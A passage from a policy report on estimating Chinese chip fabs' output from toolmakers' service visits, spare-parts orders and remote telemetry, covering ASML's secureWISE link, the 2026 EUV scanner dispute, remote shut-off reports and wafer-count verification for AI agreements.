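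The China specialist Sanne van der Lugt, in *ASML deserved better*, called the report recklessly thin because it identified neither the parts nor the machines they were for. It relied on four anonymous experts for the claim that the parts were crucial. She also noted that customers can often find a withheld part on the secondary market. Her criticism applies most strongly to the suggestion that the deliveries advanced China's military capabilities. The records are better evidence of where machines are, since an institute that orders a part for setting up a machine probably has one. They cannot show how heavily the machine is used, because one delivery of a set-up part is not evidence of wear. Nieuwsuur also could not determine which model of DUV scanner ASML had delivered to another customer, a quantum research institute in Shenzhen, though ASML presumably could from its own part numbers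 and machine files.

### Stockpiles

Even complete delivery records measure purchases, not use. The two differ by whatever the fab puts into storage:

parts used = parts delivered − growth in the fab's stock

Suppose a fab needs 20 laser chambers a year and, fearing a ban, orders 60 at once. The supplier sees orders triple and then stop for two years, while the scanners run at the same pace throughout. Over several years, deliveries would average out to actual use, but only if the supplier can keep delivering and the fab stops adding to its stock. Threats of new export controls make fabs stockpile, so orders become a less reliable measure of use when governments are most interested in them.

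Chinese fabs have reason to stockpile spare parts, though there does not seem to be a public figure for how many they hold. CXMT and YMTC, the country's leading memory-chip makers, have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Unused scanners can also supply spare parts for the ones that are running.

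A pulse count avoids this problem because a stored chamber does not fire. But if a fab stockpiles chambers and then leaves the service contract, the supplier loses both the pulse count and the orders at about the same time.

### Parts from elsewhere

Fabs can also keep scanners running without buying from ASML, using parts from dismantled scanners, independent suppliers or their own workshops. ASML estimates that 33 per cent of the machines it no longer services are still in use. That is a worldwide assumption based on past experience, and the figure for scanners in China could be very different.

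Refurbishing by local firms hides use in a similar way. Cymer used to sell a new core module at a lower price to customers who returned the worn one, and it reused some of the material. A supplier that gets the old chamber back can presumably compare the wear on the electrodes with the number of pulses the fab reports. If a local firm fits new electrodes to the old chamber instead, Cymer gets neither the chamber nor the next order. ASML's records of returned parts may also be less complete in China than elsewhere. It left its Beijing repair centre and two others out of its published figure for parts reuse, and said it wanted to improve their data.

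Chinese fabs making advanced smartphone and AI chips have reportedly upgraded their ASML scanners, notably the NXT:1980i, as well as repairing them, according to a Financial Times report cited in OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*. The fabs bought wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market. Some of these parts came from machines dismantled outside China, and independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed the parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. ASML is still allowed to do basic maintenance on the scanners but not to make upgrades that improve them much.

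The story rests on anonymous sources. Fudzilla's summary says the upgrades helped raise AI chip output, but that it was unclear whether SMIC and Huawei had obtained the full set of parts. Parts do at least seem to be available. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders told the Financial Times that Zeiss lenses were available second-hand in China, and a new Chinese-made scanner reportedly uses them.

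A scanner fitted with another company's wafer stage no longer matches ASML's records. ASML's engineers might notice on their next visit, if they still make visits. The laser is a separate unit, so its pulse count would continue, but the old conversion from pulses to passes would be wrong. If a better stage raised the scan speed from 800 to 1,000 mm per second, each pass would take 22,800 pulses instead of 28,500. An analyst who still assumed the old speed would underestimate the scanner's passes by a fifth.

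## What tools report over remote connections

If a fab allows a network connection, a toolmaker can receive daily telemetry on a machine's running hours, wafer counts and faults without sending an engineer to read them or selling any parts. But the fab can cut the connection in minutes, whereas it cannot do without engineers or parts for long.

### From the machine to the toolmaker

ASML has used the same remote-access system, secureWISE, since 2005. Reback and Gerhardt (2025) describe it in *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions*, a set of slides for a conference of PDF Solutions, the American software company that owns secureWISE. Gerhardt, an ASML engineer, says that secureWISE supports all of ASML's machines and that lithography machines need round-the-clock performance monitoring. The data travel from the fab to ASML over a private network. The slides do not mention China.

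The patent *Data sharing and networking system for integrated remote tool access* (Perry, 2008) describes the route in more detail. Its design dates from 2003 and belonged to ILS Technology, which went on to sell secureWISE. Today's system may differ. In the patent, a server inside the fab, the tool gateway, collects data from the computers in several machines and converts them to a common format. Firewalls on both sides of the gateway block unapproved traffic, so nobody outside connects directly to a machine. Another server checks what each outside user may see. The permitted data then go over an encrypted connection to a hub outside the fab, which the toolmaker reaches over its own encrypted connection. If the toolmaker asks for a file, the fab's system copies it to a holding area for the toolmaker to download.

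PDF Solutions (2025), which agreed to buy secureWISE for $130 million, said that more than 100 equipment vendors used the network to reach machines in more than 190 fabs. Connecting every vendor to every fab separately would take about 19,000 lines, while connecting them all through a hub takes about 290. The company also said that the network carries "multiple petabytes" of data a year. Even two petabytes would average almost 30 gigabytes a day for each fab. The reported figures come from the buyer, and a fab counts towards the total even if only a few of its machines are on the network.

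PDF Solutions' current product page, *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, describes much the same arrangement as the patent. A security appliance at each fab lets the fab's administrators decide who can reach which machine, and they can audit what each user did. The private network is separate from the internet.

### Four kinds of access

Gerhardt's slides list four ways ASML uses the link. One is downloading files, either when an engineer wants them or on a schedule. PDF Solutions advertises a scheduler that lets a toolmaker collect log files every day from all its machines worldwide. Scheduled downloads are probably the most useful of the four for estimating output, because they produce a continuous record without anyone having to decide each day whether to send it.

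ASML engineers can also view information about a machine in a web browser. ASML uses the same web access for automated performance monitoring, which can detect a problem sooner than a daily file can. The slides don't show how often ASML's software checks each machine.

Remote engineers can also view the machine's screen and, if an operator approves, take control of it. In Perry's design, that operator is normally standing at the machine, and only one remote user can have control at a time. The screen may show information that a fab would remove from a log, such as the name of the running recipe, but the remote engineer sees it only during the session, and the fab knows who is watching.

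Finally, ASML can send authorised commands to the equipment. The slides do not list the commands, but they include software patches and upgrades among the purposes of remote access. The link therefore carries instructions into the fab as well as data out of it, so a fab in a hostile country has reason to worry about what ASML sends to its tools as well as about losing trade secrets.

### The rules for sharing machine data

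Chipmakers and toolmakers argued about remote connections before they built them. Burggraaf's *The sudden surge and interest in wafer fab e-Diagnostics* traces the effort to April 2000, when an executive forum at International Sematech, a research consortium of chipmakers, called for a common programme to halve the cost of sending engineers to fabs. Sematech defined e-diagnostics as the ability of a supplier's authorised staff to connect to a machine from outside the factory, find faults, and configure and control it. By the end of the year it had published a guidebook. Its guidelines had four levels: simple remote access, data collection and control, automated analysis, and fault prediction.

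Early results were good enough to interest fabs. KLA resolved 25 per cent of service calls online, without a site visit. ASML was still testing a rival system between its demonstration laboratory in Arizona and its headquarters in the Netherlands. But the fabs feared for their secrets, and KLA needed six to nine months of audits to get a new customer's approval. Castain and Shade (2002) pointed out that both sides had secrets to protect. A toolmaker that exposed all its machine's data could reveal its own designs, while a chipmaker had to keep proprietary information inside the fab without preventing remote repair.

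SEMI, the industry's trade association, writes the technical standards for the data. An older pair, SECS/GEM, covers messages about events and states, such as a machine starting a batch of wafers or raising an alarm. Because SECS/GEM was poorly suited to sensors that produce readings many times a second, SEMI added Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA), also known as Interface A, in the 2000s. EDA gives each machine a parallel channel, through which a fab's software can look up the machine's sensors and subscribe to live data from the ones it needs. Cimetrix's *SEMI E132* explains that E132, the EDA security standard, sets how a machine verifies a program's identity and what the program may then read.

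These standards connect a machine to the fab's own computers, and the toolmaker's remote access is a separate arrangement. A scanner from ASML and an etcher from Tokyo Electron can report their states in the same format, so the fab probably holds a fuller record of its production than any single toolmaker. ASML's data could at best cover the lithography steps. An outsider with access to the fab's database could follow wafers from one company's machines to another's.

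### Machine health and process data

Telemetry includes both machine-health data and process data. Machine-health data describe the equipment, including its temperatures, vibration, laser energy, error codes and running hours. Process data describe how the fab is using it, including recipes, layer names, line widths and defect maps. An outsider could use machine-health data to estimate how many wafers a scanner exposed. Process data would be more useful for determining whether those wafers held 7 nm or 28 nm chips, but fabs have good commercial reasons to keep these data private.

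Fabs sometimes share wafer data with their tool suppliers. Dave Hemker, then a vice-president at Lam Research, told Burggraaf that a supplier with data only from the machine may give slower and less useful advice. Maps of defects and of how evenly a step has treated the wafer allow more targeted help. So a fab with a difficult process, such as multi-patterning, might gain the most from sharing the data that reveal that process.

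Machine data can also reveal the process indirectly. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing And Advanced Technical Service*, Eyal Shekel of Tokyo Electron described software that predicts every wafer's measurements from equipment data. The software also needs measurements from earlier wafers, which the fab could withhold. Without them, a toolmaker might still notice longer steps or changed plasma settings, but would have trouble working out what the fab was making.

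A scanner log that recorded both wafers exposed and laser pulses fired would be clearly better than counting worn parts. The analyst would no longer have to assume 28,500 pulses per wafer pass, and a change in the ratio of pulses to wafers would suggest that the fab was printing different layers. It is unclear which of these fields ASML's standard download sends out of the fab.

Fabs can limit what the data reveal by filtering them. In Perry's example, one user sees a machine's temperature only when it exceeds 50 degrees, while another sees only the words "high" or "low". Filters can also stop a toolmaker from combining data from several machines to build up a picture of the whole production line.

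Averaging has a similar effect. In Perry's example, the system keeps five-second averages for a day and hourly averages for 15 days. A scanner working at 275 wafers an hour spends about 13 seconds on each, so five-second averages would give two or three readings per wafer, which might show the pause between wafers and the change from one layer to the next. An hourly average would merge up to 275 wafers into one number. The outsider could still tell that the scanner was working, and perhaps roughly how hard, but would lose most clues about what it was printing.

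### Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron

Applied Materials normally puts a server in the customer's fab to gather data on its machines. Farah, a product director at Applied who described the service in 2020, says each machine has several thousand sensors and the company picks out the ones that matter most to the customer's process. Applied's software uses the readings to predict failures, restart idle machines and analyse how recipes perform. Farah says the customer fully controls access to the server.

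Sending data beyond the fab is optional. Customers can add Remote Connectivity to their contract, which lets Applied's specialists elsewhere help the local engineers with a fault. If they decline, the local engineers connect to the server on site. Customers who only buy parts, or who pay for help by the hour, do not get the digital tools. The 37,000 process chambers on Applied's AIx platform may include many whose data never leave the building, so the total is a poor measure of how much staff at Applied's American headquarters can see.

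Tokyo Electron's TELeMetrics service analyses readings from a machine's sensors over a remote connection. Shekel said that when the pandemic stopped travel, the company's staff used secure connections to inspect parameters and logs or change a machine's set-up. They also used augmented-reality glasses to guide people in the fab, and brought a machine into production at a European site without major delays. Tokyo Electron (2025) has since announced Epsira, which it describes as a digital infrastructure for connecting equipment data with work in the field, but it did not explain in the announcement who controls the data.

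Etchers and deposition machines get fewer visits than scanners, so telemetry could fill a larger gap for those machines. It would measure plasma hours directly, which analysts can estimate only roughly from orders to replace worn rings. For the most advanced Chinese fabs, Tokyo Electron is a more likely source of telemetry than Applied Materials, because Applied needs an American licence to support them.

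### Who can switch the link off

The fab has the most control. It houses the server and the security appliance, sets the passwords and filters, and can end a session or unplug the cable. KLA told Burggraaf that its customers were "100% in control" of which employees could connect, when, for how long and to what data. Fabs seem to have kept that control in the newer systems.

The toolmaker can also end the connection, and so can PDF Solutions, which runs the network between toolmaker and fab. Because PDF Solutions is American, the US government could perhaps close the network to certain Chinese fabs even if ASML and the Dutch government wanted to keep it open. ASML would then need another connection or have to rely on files its engineers collected on site.

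An outsider also has to work out why a link has stopped sending data. PDF Solutions reports that its server has 99.904 per cent availability, or about eight hours of downtime a year. A gap of several weeks would almost certainly have another cause, such as a fault in the fab's own network, a stopped machine, or a decision to disconnect. The toolmaker may need to call the fab to find out which, and would then depend on the fab's answer.

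Encryption stops others from reading or changing the data on their way to the toolmaker, but it does not remove that dependence, because the fab owns the gateway that collects the data before they leave. A fab that wanted to hide production could send altered or incomplete logs. It would have to keep them consistent with the machine's counters, its laser pulses and its need for parts, and a visiting engineer might notice a mismatch. A fab that banned both engineer visits and remote commands could hide production much more easily.

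### What is known about Chinese fabs

There seems to be no reliable public account of which Chinese fabs let foreign toolmakers connect, or of what data those fabs filter out. PDF Solutions names no Chinese fab among the 190, but it says secureWISE is in more than 90 per cent of the world's fabs that use 300 mm wafers, the size used for nearly all advanced chips. China has well over a tenth of those fabs, so if the figure is right, the network must reach some Chinese fabs.

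The fabs in China that connect their tools may not be the ones most important to monitor. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all run 300 mm fabs in China, and a foreign owner that uses remote connections at home would probably use them there too. Chinese-owned fabs making older chips also have reason to connect, since a stopped scanner is expensive and they have less to hide. SMIC has the strongest reasons to refuse at its 7 nm lines. But it may also need the help most there, because multi-patterning demands such precise machines, so it may connect them briefly when something breaks and keep them offline otherwise.

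The pseudonymous @lithos_graphein claims that ASML collects data its Chinese customers cannot see. Even if true, the claim would not show that the tools send this data over a remote connection, because an engineer could copy the files during a visit and take them away.

Chinese data law adds to the uncertainty. Since 2022 a company has needed a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it sends "important data" abroad. Rules from 2024 let companies assume that their data are not important unless the authorities have told them otherwise, directly or in a published notice. Officials do not seem to have said publicly whether they classify the logs of advanced chipmaking machines as important data. If they do, a fab might have to stop routine downloads even if its engineers wanted them to continue.

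It is also unclear how the security agencies regard toolmakers' links, but they have raised concerns about a similar risk. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 AI chip. It cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia had mature technology for shutting chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The same complaint would be easier to make about a scanner with a working connection to its foreign maker, because nobody disputes that the connection exists.

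### The search for a missing EUV scanner

ASML relied partly on its remote connections in the 2026 dispute over whether an EUV scanner had reached China. Howard Lutnick raised his concern with the company's leaders in a series of meetings. After one in April, ASML began circulating its account of the machines in Washington, titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg made the dispute public in June, in an article that The Straits Times also ran as *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*.

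The document listed 314 machines in use and 26 retired ones, which together make up all 340 that ASML had produced. It also said that the company could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity", which should include someone unplugging a machine to move it.

Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that the company went further in public, telling Reuters it had never shipped to China an EUV machine or "any component, module or equipment specially designed" for one. The Dutch foreign ministry replied that it enforced its export rules very strictly. In late June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to make the same case to Lutnick. Sjoerdsma told The Economist on 2 July that his government was not investigating the allegation but would if there were anything to investigate.

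The Commerce Department would not tell Bloomberg whether it had any evidence. According to Jacobs, senior officials speaking anonymously claimed to have evidence that ASML had sent Chinese customers special transport equipment and other components for EUV systems, but they did not provide records. ASML denied this. People briefed on Lutnick's claim told The Economist it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which leaves its basis unclear. DutchNews noted that the United States had voiced similar suspicions before without producing proof.

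ASML's case is strong against the simplest version of the allegation, that someone moved a complete working scanner to China. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and it would have to disappear from a fab in one of a few countries and stop sending data to ASML. To hide its absence, the fab would have to send ASML convincing false data for months and explain to ASML's visiting engineers why they could not see the machine.

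A dismantled scanner sends no data, so ASML has to account for the 26 retired machines from its records of what happened to them and their parts. Remote connections also cannot rule out that components reached China, because a mirror or a light-source module sends no location data once somebody has taken it out of the machine, and spare components may never have been in one. According to The Economist, some experts who doubted that a whole machine had gone to China thought that components might have, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The monitoring also does not cover a prototype that Chinese engineers built themselves.

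Even for the 314 working machines, outsiders have to trust ASML's data or verify it. Checking a small sample would not help much. If one machine were missing, an inspector who visited 50 of the 314 at random would have a 16 per cent chance of finding out. But 314 is few enough to check every one, and the customers are companies such as TSMC and Intel in countries friendly to the United States. An American official who doubted ASML's list could ask these customers to confirm the serial numbers. Nobody appears to have reported that the Commerce Department did so.

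It would be much harder to use the same argument for the DUV scanners in China, although there are roughly as many of them and secureWISE supports them. The alarm works for EUV because the machines are nearly always connected, so a lost connection stands out. The value of the alarm depends on how often ordinary machines go quiet:

share of silent machines that someone is secretly moving = m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × d)

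Here m is the share of all machines that someone is secretly moving in a given month, and d is the share of the other machines that go silent in that month for innocent reasons. Suppose m is one in 1,000 and a machine always goes silent when it moves. If 1 per cent of the others go silent, about one silent machine in 11 is on the move, and ASML could investigate them all. If Chinese fabs keep 30 per cent of their scanners offline, the figure falls to about one in 300, and silence is almost useless to ASML as a warning. These numbers are illustrative, but a fab can make the alarm less useful by disconnecting its machines often.

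ASML's defence may have made that more likely. A Chinese fab manager who read it would have learned that ASML uses its remote connections to notice when a machine stops, behaves strangely or moves, and that the company is willing to tell Washington what it knows. The document covered only EUV machines outside China, but a fab that had moved an immersion scanner to a 7 nm line would not want ASML to be able to write a similar one about DUV machines.

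### Shutting down scanners remotely

Two years earlier, reports about Taiwan had given Chinese fabs a more serious reason to distrust the link. American officials had privately worried about what would happen to Taiwan's chip plants if China invaded. When the Dutch government asked ASML about this, the company assured officials that it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines, according to anonymous sources in *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post. The Netherlands had also simulated an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

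TNW (2024) reported that ASML could stop its machines remotely through the software updates they need during maintenance. That fits Gerhardt's description of the remote link, which carries patches and commands, but neither his slides nor the news reports show that ASML has a special shut-off command. Stopping a machine might require only an update that will not run or an expired software licence.

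TSMC seemed comfortable with the idea of a shut-off. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had told CNN that an invasion would leave its fabs "non-operable". The company had less to fear from ASML than from an invader. EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts anyway, so a shut-off would mainly have made them stop at once.

A Chinese fab would see a remote shut-off differently, because it would be the target. It would also lose more, since DUV scanners can run for months between specialised services and a fab with a stock of parts might expect to keep going for a long time after a ban. A remote shut-off could take that time away. Nobody has reported that ASML can disable its DUV scanners in China, but the fab cannot easily rule it out, because ASML's machines run on millions of lines of software that the fab did not write. ASML had trouble proving to Lutnick that no scanner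 was missing, and it would have about as much trouble proving to SMIC that no shut-off command exists.

ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, according to Bangkok Post. That would partly reassure a chipmaker worried about its recipes, but a toolmaker can stop a machine without knowing what it is printing.

A fab can send data out without letting commands in. Perry's design includes a session in which the remote user can only watch. If the fab does not trust software to enforce that limit, it can install a data diode, hardware that passes data in only one direction. It could then load updates from a disk, testing them on one scanner first. ASML would still receive the logs, but its engineers could no longer fix faults remotely, so the fab would get much less in return for being monitored.

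## From machine activity to wafer counts

Counters, worn laser parts and telemetry can each lead to an estimate of how many wafer passes a scanner made. To find out how many wafers the fab made, an analyst has to divide that number by the passes each wafer needs:

wafers = total passes ÷ passes per wafer

The divisor depends on what the fab is making, which outsiders often don't know. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* warned in early 2023 that Western governments did not know which processes China's DUV machines were running, and that fabs could regroup the machines to make more advanced chips.

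### Passes per wafer

Fabs print the finest layers on immersion scanners and many of the others on "dry" scanners, which have no water under the lens and, according to ASML, cost less to buy and maintain. Dividing immersion passes by the total number of layers therefore gives the wrong wafer count. Jones (2018), in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, counted 83 masks for a 7 nm process without EUV, and each mask requires at least one exposure.

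Only about 34 of those exposures need immersion, if ASML's figure is right. The ASML executive Martin van den Brink gave that number in 2014, compared with nine steps using EUV, according to a news report quoted in the forum thread *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* still gives 34 as the upper figure for 7 nm. ASML wanted to sell EUV scanners, so it had a reason to make immersion look laborious. eeNews Europe reported that ASML also claimed some 7 nm layers might need patterning as many as 13 times. The lithography blogger chentfred, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, counts at most five masks for a quadruple-patterned layer of wires, with one for the ridges and four to cut the lines to length.

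Jones's list of layers still adds up to about 34 immersion exposures. He says EUV could replace 23 of them in a 7 nm process. Those 23 print the finest wires, the contacts (which join wires to transistors) and the vias (which join one layer of wires to the next). The transistors themselves would need perhaps five or six more exposures, and the slightly coarser wires higher up would need about the same number.

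SMIC's newest process, N+3, probably needs a few more passes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor and found that the wires in its lowest layer were 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre, compared with 40 nm in the previous process. This suggests that the layer now needs quadruple patterning, where double patterning used to be enough. N+3's transistors are only about as dense as those of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-family process, although some analysts class N+3 as a 5 nm process. Forty passes is therefore a reasonable round figure for SMIC's advanced wafers. That figure would rise with the next process, in which Ahmad and Wagner expect another layer of wires to need quadruple patterning.

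Outsiders can check the figure without the fab's help. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* gives subscribers the complete mask set for the same phone processor, worked out from the chip itself. A finished chip shows how many exposures the process requires, but not how many the fab had to repeat.

Jones counted 111 masks for a true 5 nm process without EUV, 28 more than at 7 nm. If all the extra masks need immersion, each wafer would make about 62 immersion passes. A 28 nm process can print nearly all its fine layers in one exposure each, so ten passes is a cautious assumption and the real number may be lower.

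| Process, without EUV | Immersion passes per wafer | Wafers from 1.75 million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 10 (assumed) | 175,000 |
| 7 nm, ASML's figure | 34 | 51,000 |
| 7 nm, round figure for SMIC | 40 | 44,000 |
| 5 nm, from Jones's mask counts | about 62 | 28,000 |

### One scanner for a year

A laser chamber with a life of 50 billion pulses would last for the 1.75 million passes in the table, roughly a year's work for one busy scanner. Those passes could produce 44,000 advanced wafers or 175,000 ordinary ones.

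Both figures assume that every pass put a useful layer on a wafer that the fab went on to finish. In practice, some passes go to test wafers, which the fab runs to check focus and alignment. Others are repeats, because a fab that finds a layer in the wrong place can strip the resist and print again. If t is the share of passes that go to test wafers and r is the share of layers the fab reprints, the formula becomes:

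wafers = total passes × (1 − t) ÷ (passes per wafer × (1 + r))

If test wafers take 10 per cent of the passes and the fab reprints 5 per cent of layers, the estimate falls from 44,000 advanced wafers to 37,500. If those rates are 20 and 10 per cent, which might be realistic for a fab still learning a difficult process, it falls to about 32,000. These rates are guesses because fabs don't disclose the real ones, but even the higher rates change the estimate much less than confusing 7 nm wafers with 28 nm ones would.

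Idle time affects the estimate only when the analyst knows how many scanners a fab has but not their counter readings, because the counters don't advance while the machines are idle. A scanner that exposed 275 wafers an hour without stopping would make 2.4 million passes a year, enough for 60,000 advanced wafers. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, put the long-run utilisation of fabs at around 80 per cent. If scanners matched that rate, the figure would be 48,000. At the 65 per cent that Cymer's service intervals imply, it would be 39,000. The estimate also depends slightly on the scanner model. De Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*, report that ASML raised throughput from 250 to 275 wafers an hour with the NXT:1980Di because multi-patterning requires more exposures.

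Passes also happen before wafers are finished. Jones allows about 1.5 days of production time for each exposure, so a wafer that needs 83 masks spends about four months in the fab. SEMI uses the same four months for a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, so 400,000 unfinished wafers are inside at any time. While production is steady, the delay doesn't affect the wafer estimate. But a new 7 nm line would make passes for about four months before its first wafers came out, so an analyst watching the scanners would see the expansion well before anyone could buy the chips.

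### Telling advanced wafers from ordinary ones

Many fabs make several products at once, and then 1.75 million passes fits any mixture between the two extremes. A count of all the wafers, N, would settle it:

advanced wafers = (total passes − 10 × N) ÷ (40 − 10)

If the fab made 80,000 wafers in total, about 32,000 of them were advanced. If ordinary wafers need only six passes, the estimate rises to about 37,000, so the method tolerates some error in the assumptions. N is hard to get because the fab has no need to share it.

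Without it, an analyst has to look for signs of multi-patterning, such as a request for closely matched scanners. The toolmaker also sees the overlay on its own test wafers during servicing, but the results on the fab's products are secret.

Makers of memory chips want closely matched scanners too. CXMT uses immersion multi-patterning for its newest DRAM, the working memory in computers. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that CXMT should be starting about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast about 60,000 a month in 2026 for all of SMIC's 7 nm and finer processes. An analyst with only nationwide totals could easily mistake growth in memory for growth in AI processors. The toolmaker knows each machine's address, which would prevent most of that confusion.

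The dose of light is a weaker clue because the ratio of pulses to passes gives only an average over dozens of layers, and the dose for each layer is in the recipe.

The sequence of layers would be far more useful. Wafers travel in sealed boxes of 25, and the fab's records show which box went to which scanner and with which mask. An analyst with these records could count how often the same box came back. If the fab split the contacts three ways, the records would show three exposures, each with a different mask and followed by an etch. But the names of boxes and masks can identify customers and products, so fabs have strong reasons to remove them from any data they send out.

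The ratio of etching to lithography can be calculated without any of those names. An ordinary layer needs one exposure and usually one main etch. Quadruple patterning with sidewalls takes one lithography step and two depositions, according to Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*, and etching follows each deposition. A 7 nm line should therefore do more etching and deposition per exposure than a 28 nm line. So should a plant that makes 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage, because its makers add capacity by stacking layers. Jones says this depends more on deposition and etching than on lithography. The total counts are less sensitive than recipes, but no single toolmaker has them all. ASML would know the exposures, while Tokyo Electron, Lam Research and Applied Materials would each know some of the etching and deposition. They would have to pool data about a shared customer, or the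 fab would have to supply the ratio.

### Counting at a step no wafer can skip

An analyst who can't identify a fab's products can still set an upper limit on its advanced output. If every 7 nm wafer needs at least 30 immersion passes, and the count covers every immersion scanner in the fab, 7 nm output can't exceed total passes divided by 30, whatever the fab does with its other machines. With 1.75 million passes, the limit is about 58,000 wafers. The fab can't get around this limit by lying about its products, because every ordinary wafer uses passes that could have gone to an advanced one. The divisor should be the lowest plausible number of passes per wafer, since a higher one might set the limit below the fab's real output.

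*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests a cruder method, in which inspectors use a plant's floor area or number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on how many chips it could make. For China as a whole, a machine count gives a very loose limit. If all 343 immersion scanners that CTS counted were busy, they could make about 600 million passes a year, enough for 1.7 million advanced wafers a month. That is nearly 30 times the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC. Making 60,000 would take only about 17 busy scanners, or more in practice, because fabs keep some machines for particular layers. Such forecasts are uncertain too. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus cites the investment bank TD Cowen's estimate that SMIC's 7 nm capacity would be only about 20,000 wafers a month in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expected 45,000 for 7 nm and finer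 processes by the end of that year.

A limit for a single fab is much tighter, but only if the count misses no machine. How much one missing scanner matters depends on what the inspectors count. If they count only one layer that every wafer needs, such as the one that forms the transistors, a scanner outside the count could print that layer on 6,600 wafers a day. At that rate, it could process SMIC's forecast output for all of 2026, about 720,000 wafers, in less than four months. The wafers could then make their other passes on scanners the inspectors monitor, and the inspectors' total for the counted layer would still be zero.

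Counting every immersion pass limits the undercount from a hidden scanner to the passes that scanner makes itself. Even running nonstop, it could add no more than about 80,000 wafers a year, at 30 passes each. Those wafers could still yield many AI chips. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 has two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres, and roughly 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer. The consultant Sam Wang told LaPedus that between 25 and 46 per cent of the dies on SMIC's 7 nm wafers might work, depending on their size. One busy scanner's 44,000 wafers would then supply dies for 0.8 to 1.4 million processors, compared with Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend units of all types in 2026. Huawei would probably run out of high-bandwidth memory first. Wafer counts alone do not show which chips a fab made or where they went.

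The larger problem is that inspectors who have missed one scanner can't be sure they have missed only one, so they can't put an upper limit on the wafer count. A list of Tokyo Electron's tracks would help, because fabs buy a track with every scanner and the company held 89 per cent of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. A Tokyo Electron track without a known scanner beside it would be worth investigating, although neither company's list would include a Chinese-made scanner with a Chinese-made track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes the stricter approach of halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot monitor.

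### The three channels compared

The errors in this table are for pass counts. Converting passes to wafers can add an error of a factor of four or more if the product mix is unknown.

| Channel | What it measures | Delay | Likely error in passes | Ease of falsifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service visits | Wafer counter, running hours, condition and location | A day with resident engineers, about six months at small plants | Very small for machines the engineer can read | Hard: the fab must alter the counter or get the engineer to misreport it |
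| Spare parts | Wear on lasers and chamber parts | A month for pulse bills, a few months for etcher rings, up to a year for laser chambers | Tens of per cent for one scanner, and much more if the fab stockpiles | Easy for parts orders, through stockpiling or other suppliers; harder for pulse bills |
| Telemetry | Passes, pulses, hours and faults | A day or less | Very small if the logs are complete | Easy to cut off, harder to fake consistently |

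Telemetry is the best of the three sources while it lasts, and evidence from service visits is the hardest to falsify. Spare parts give the least accurate estimate, but they provide a check on the logs, because a fab that sends false logs still wears out its lasers. An estimate this rough reveals only large falsifications. If the estimate from parts is 1.75 million passes and could be wrong by 30 per cent either way, logs showing 1.3 million would look acceptable. The fab could then hide a quarter of its work, or about 11,000 advanced wafers a year for each scanner.

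If that error came from a wrong guess about scan speed, adding more scanners would not shrink it much, because the same mistake would apply to every machine of that model. An engineer could correct it in one visit by reading the wafer and pulse counters on a single scanner, which would show how many pulses a pass actually takes there. The analyst could then use that figure for similar machines until the fab changed its products.

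## Proposals to use toolmakers' information for verification

Export licensing already gives governments some of what the toolmakers know. A company that wants to ship a controlled machine to China has to tell its government's licensing office the model, the buyer, the address and the intended use. Officials can ask questions, attach conditions or refuse the license. But the company applies before the machine is installed, so the application records only how the buyer said it would use the machine.

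### What export officials learn now

Officials can also check on goods after delivery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, cites the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks American arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after arrival. The Commerce Department makes similar checks on goods with both civilian and military uses, including chipmaking machines. In China its officers need the commerce ministry's cooperation. To press for it, Washington has been able since October 2022 to put a company on a list that makes exports to it harder if the company's government holds up a check for 60 days. After another 60 days the company can go on the Entity List, which means that most American exports to it need a licence. But a visit that both governments arranged in advance shows little more than where a machine was that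 day.

The toolmakers' sales records cover far more machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP based its October 2025 report on them. All five toolmakers gave the committee figures for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, including data on their 30 largest customers in China. The committee took the figures as accurate and did not look for illegal sales.

The records are useful for identifying who is building what. Eight Chinese companies were among the 30 largest customers of each of the five toolmakers, and five of the eight were under American restrictions: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and three companies that the committee ties to Huawei (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn). A company that buys heavily from all five toolmakers is probably equipping a whole production line.

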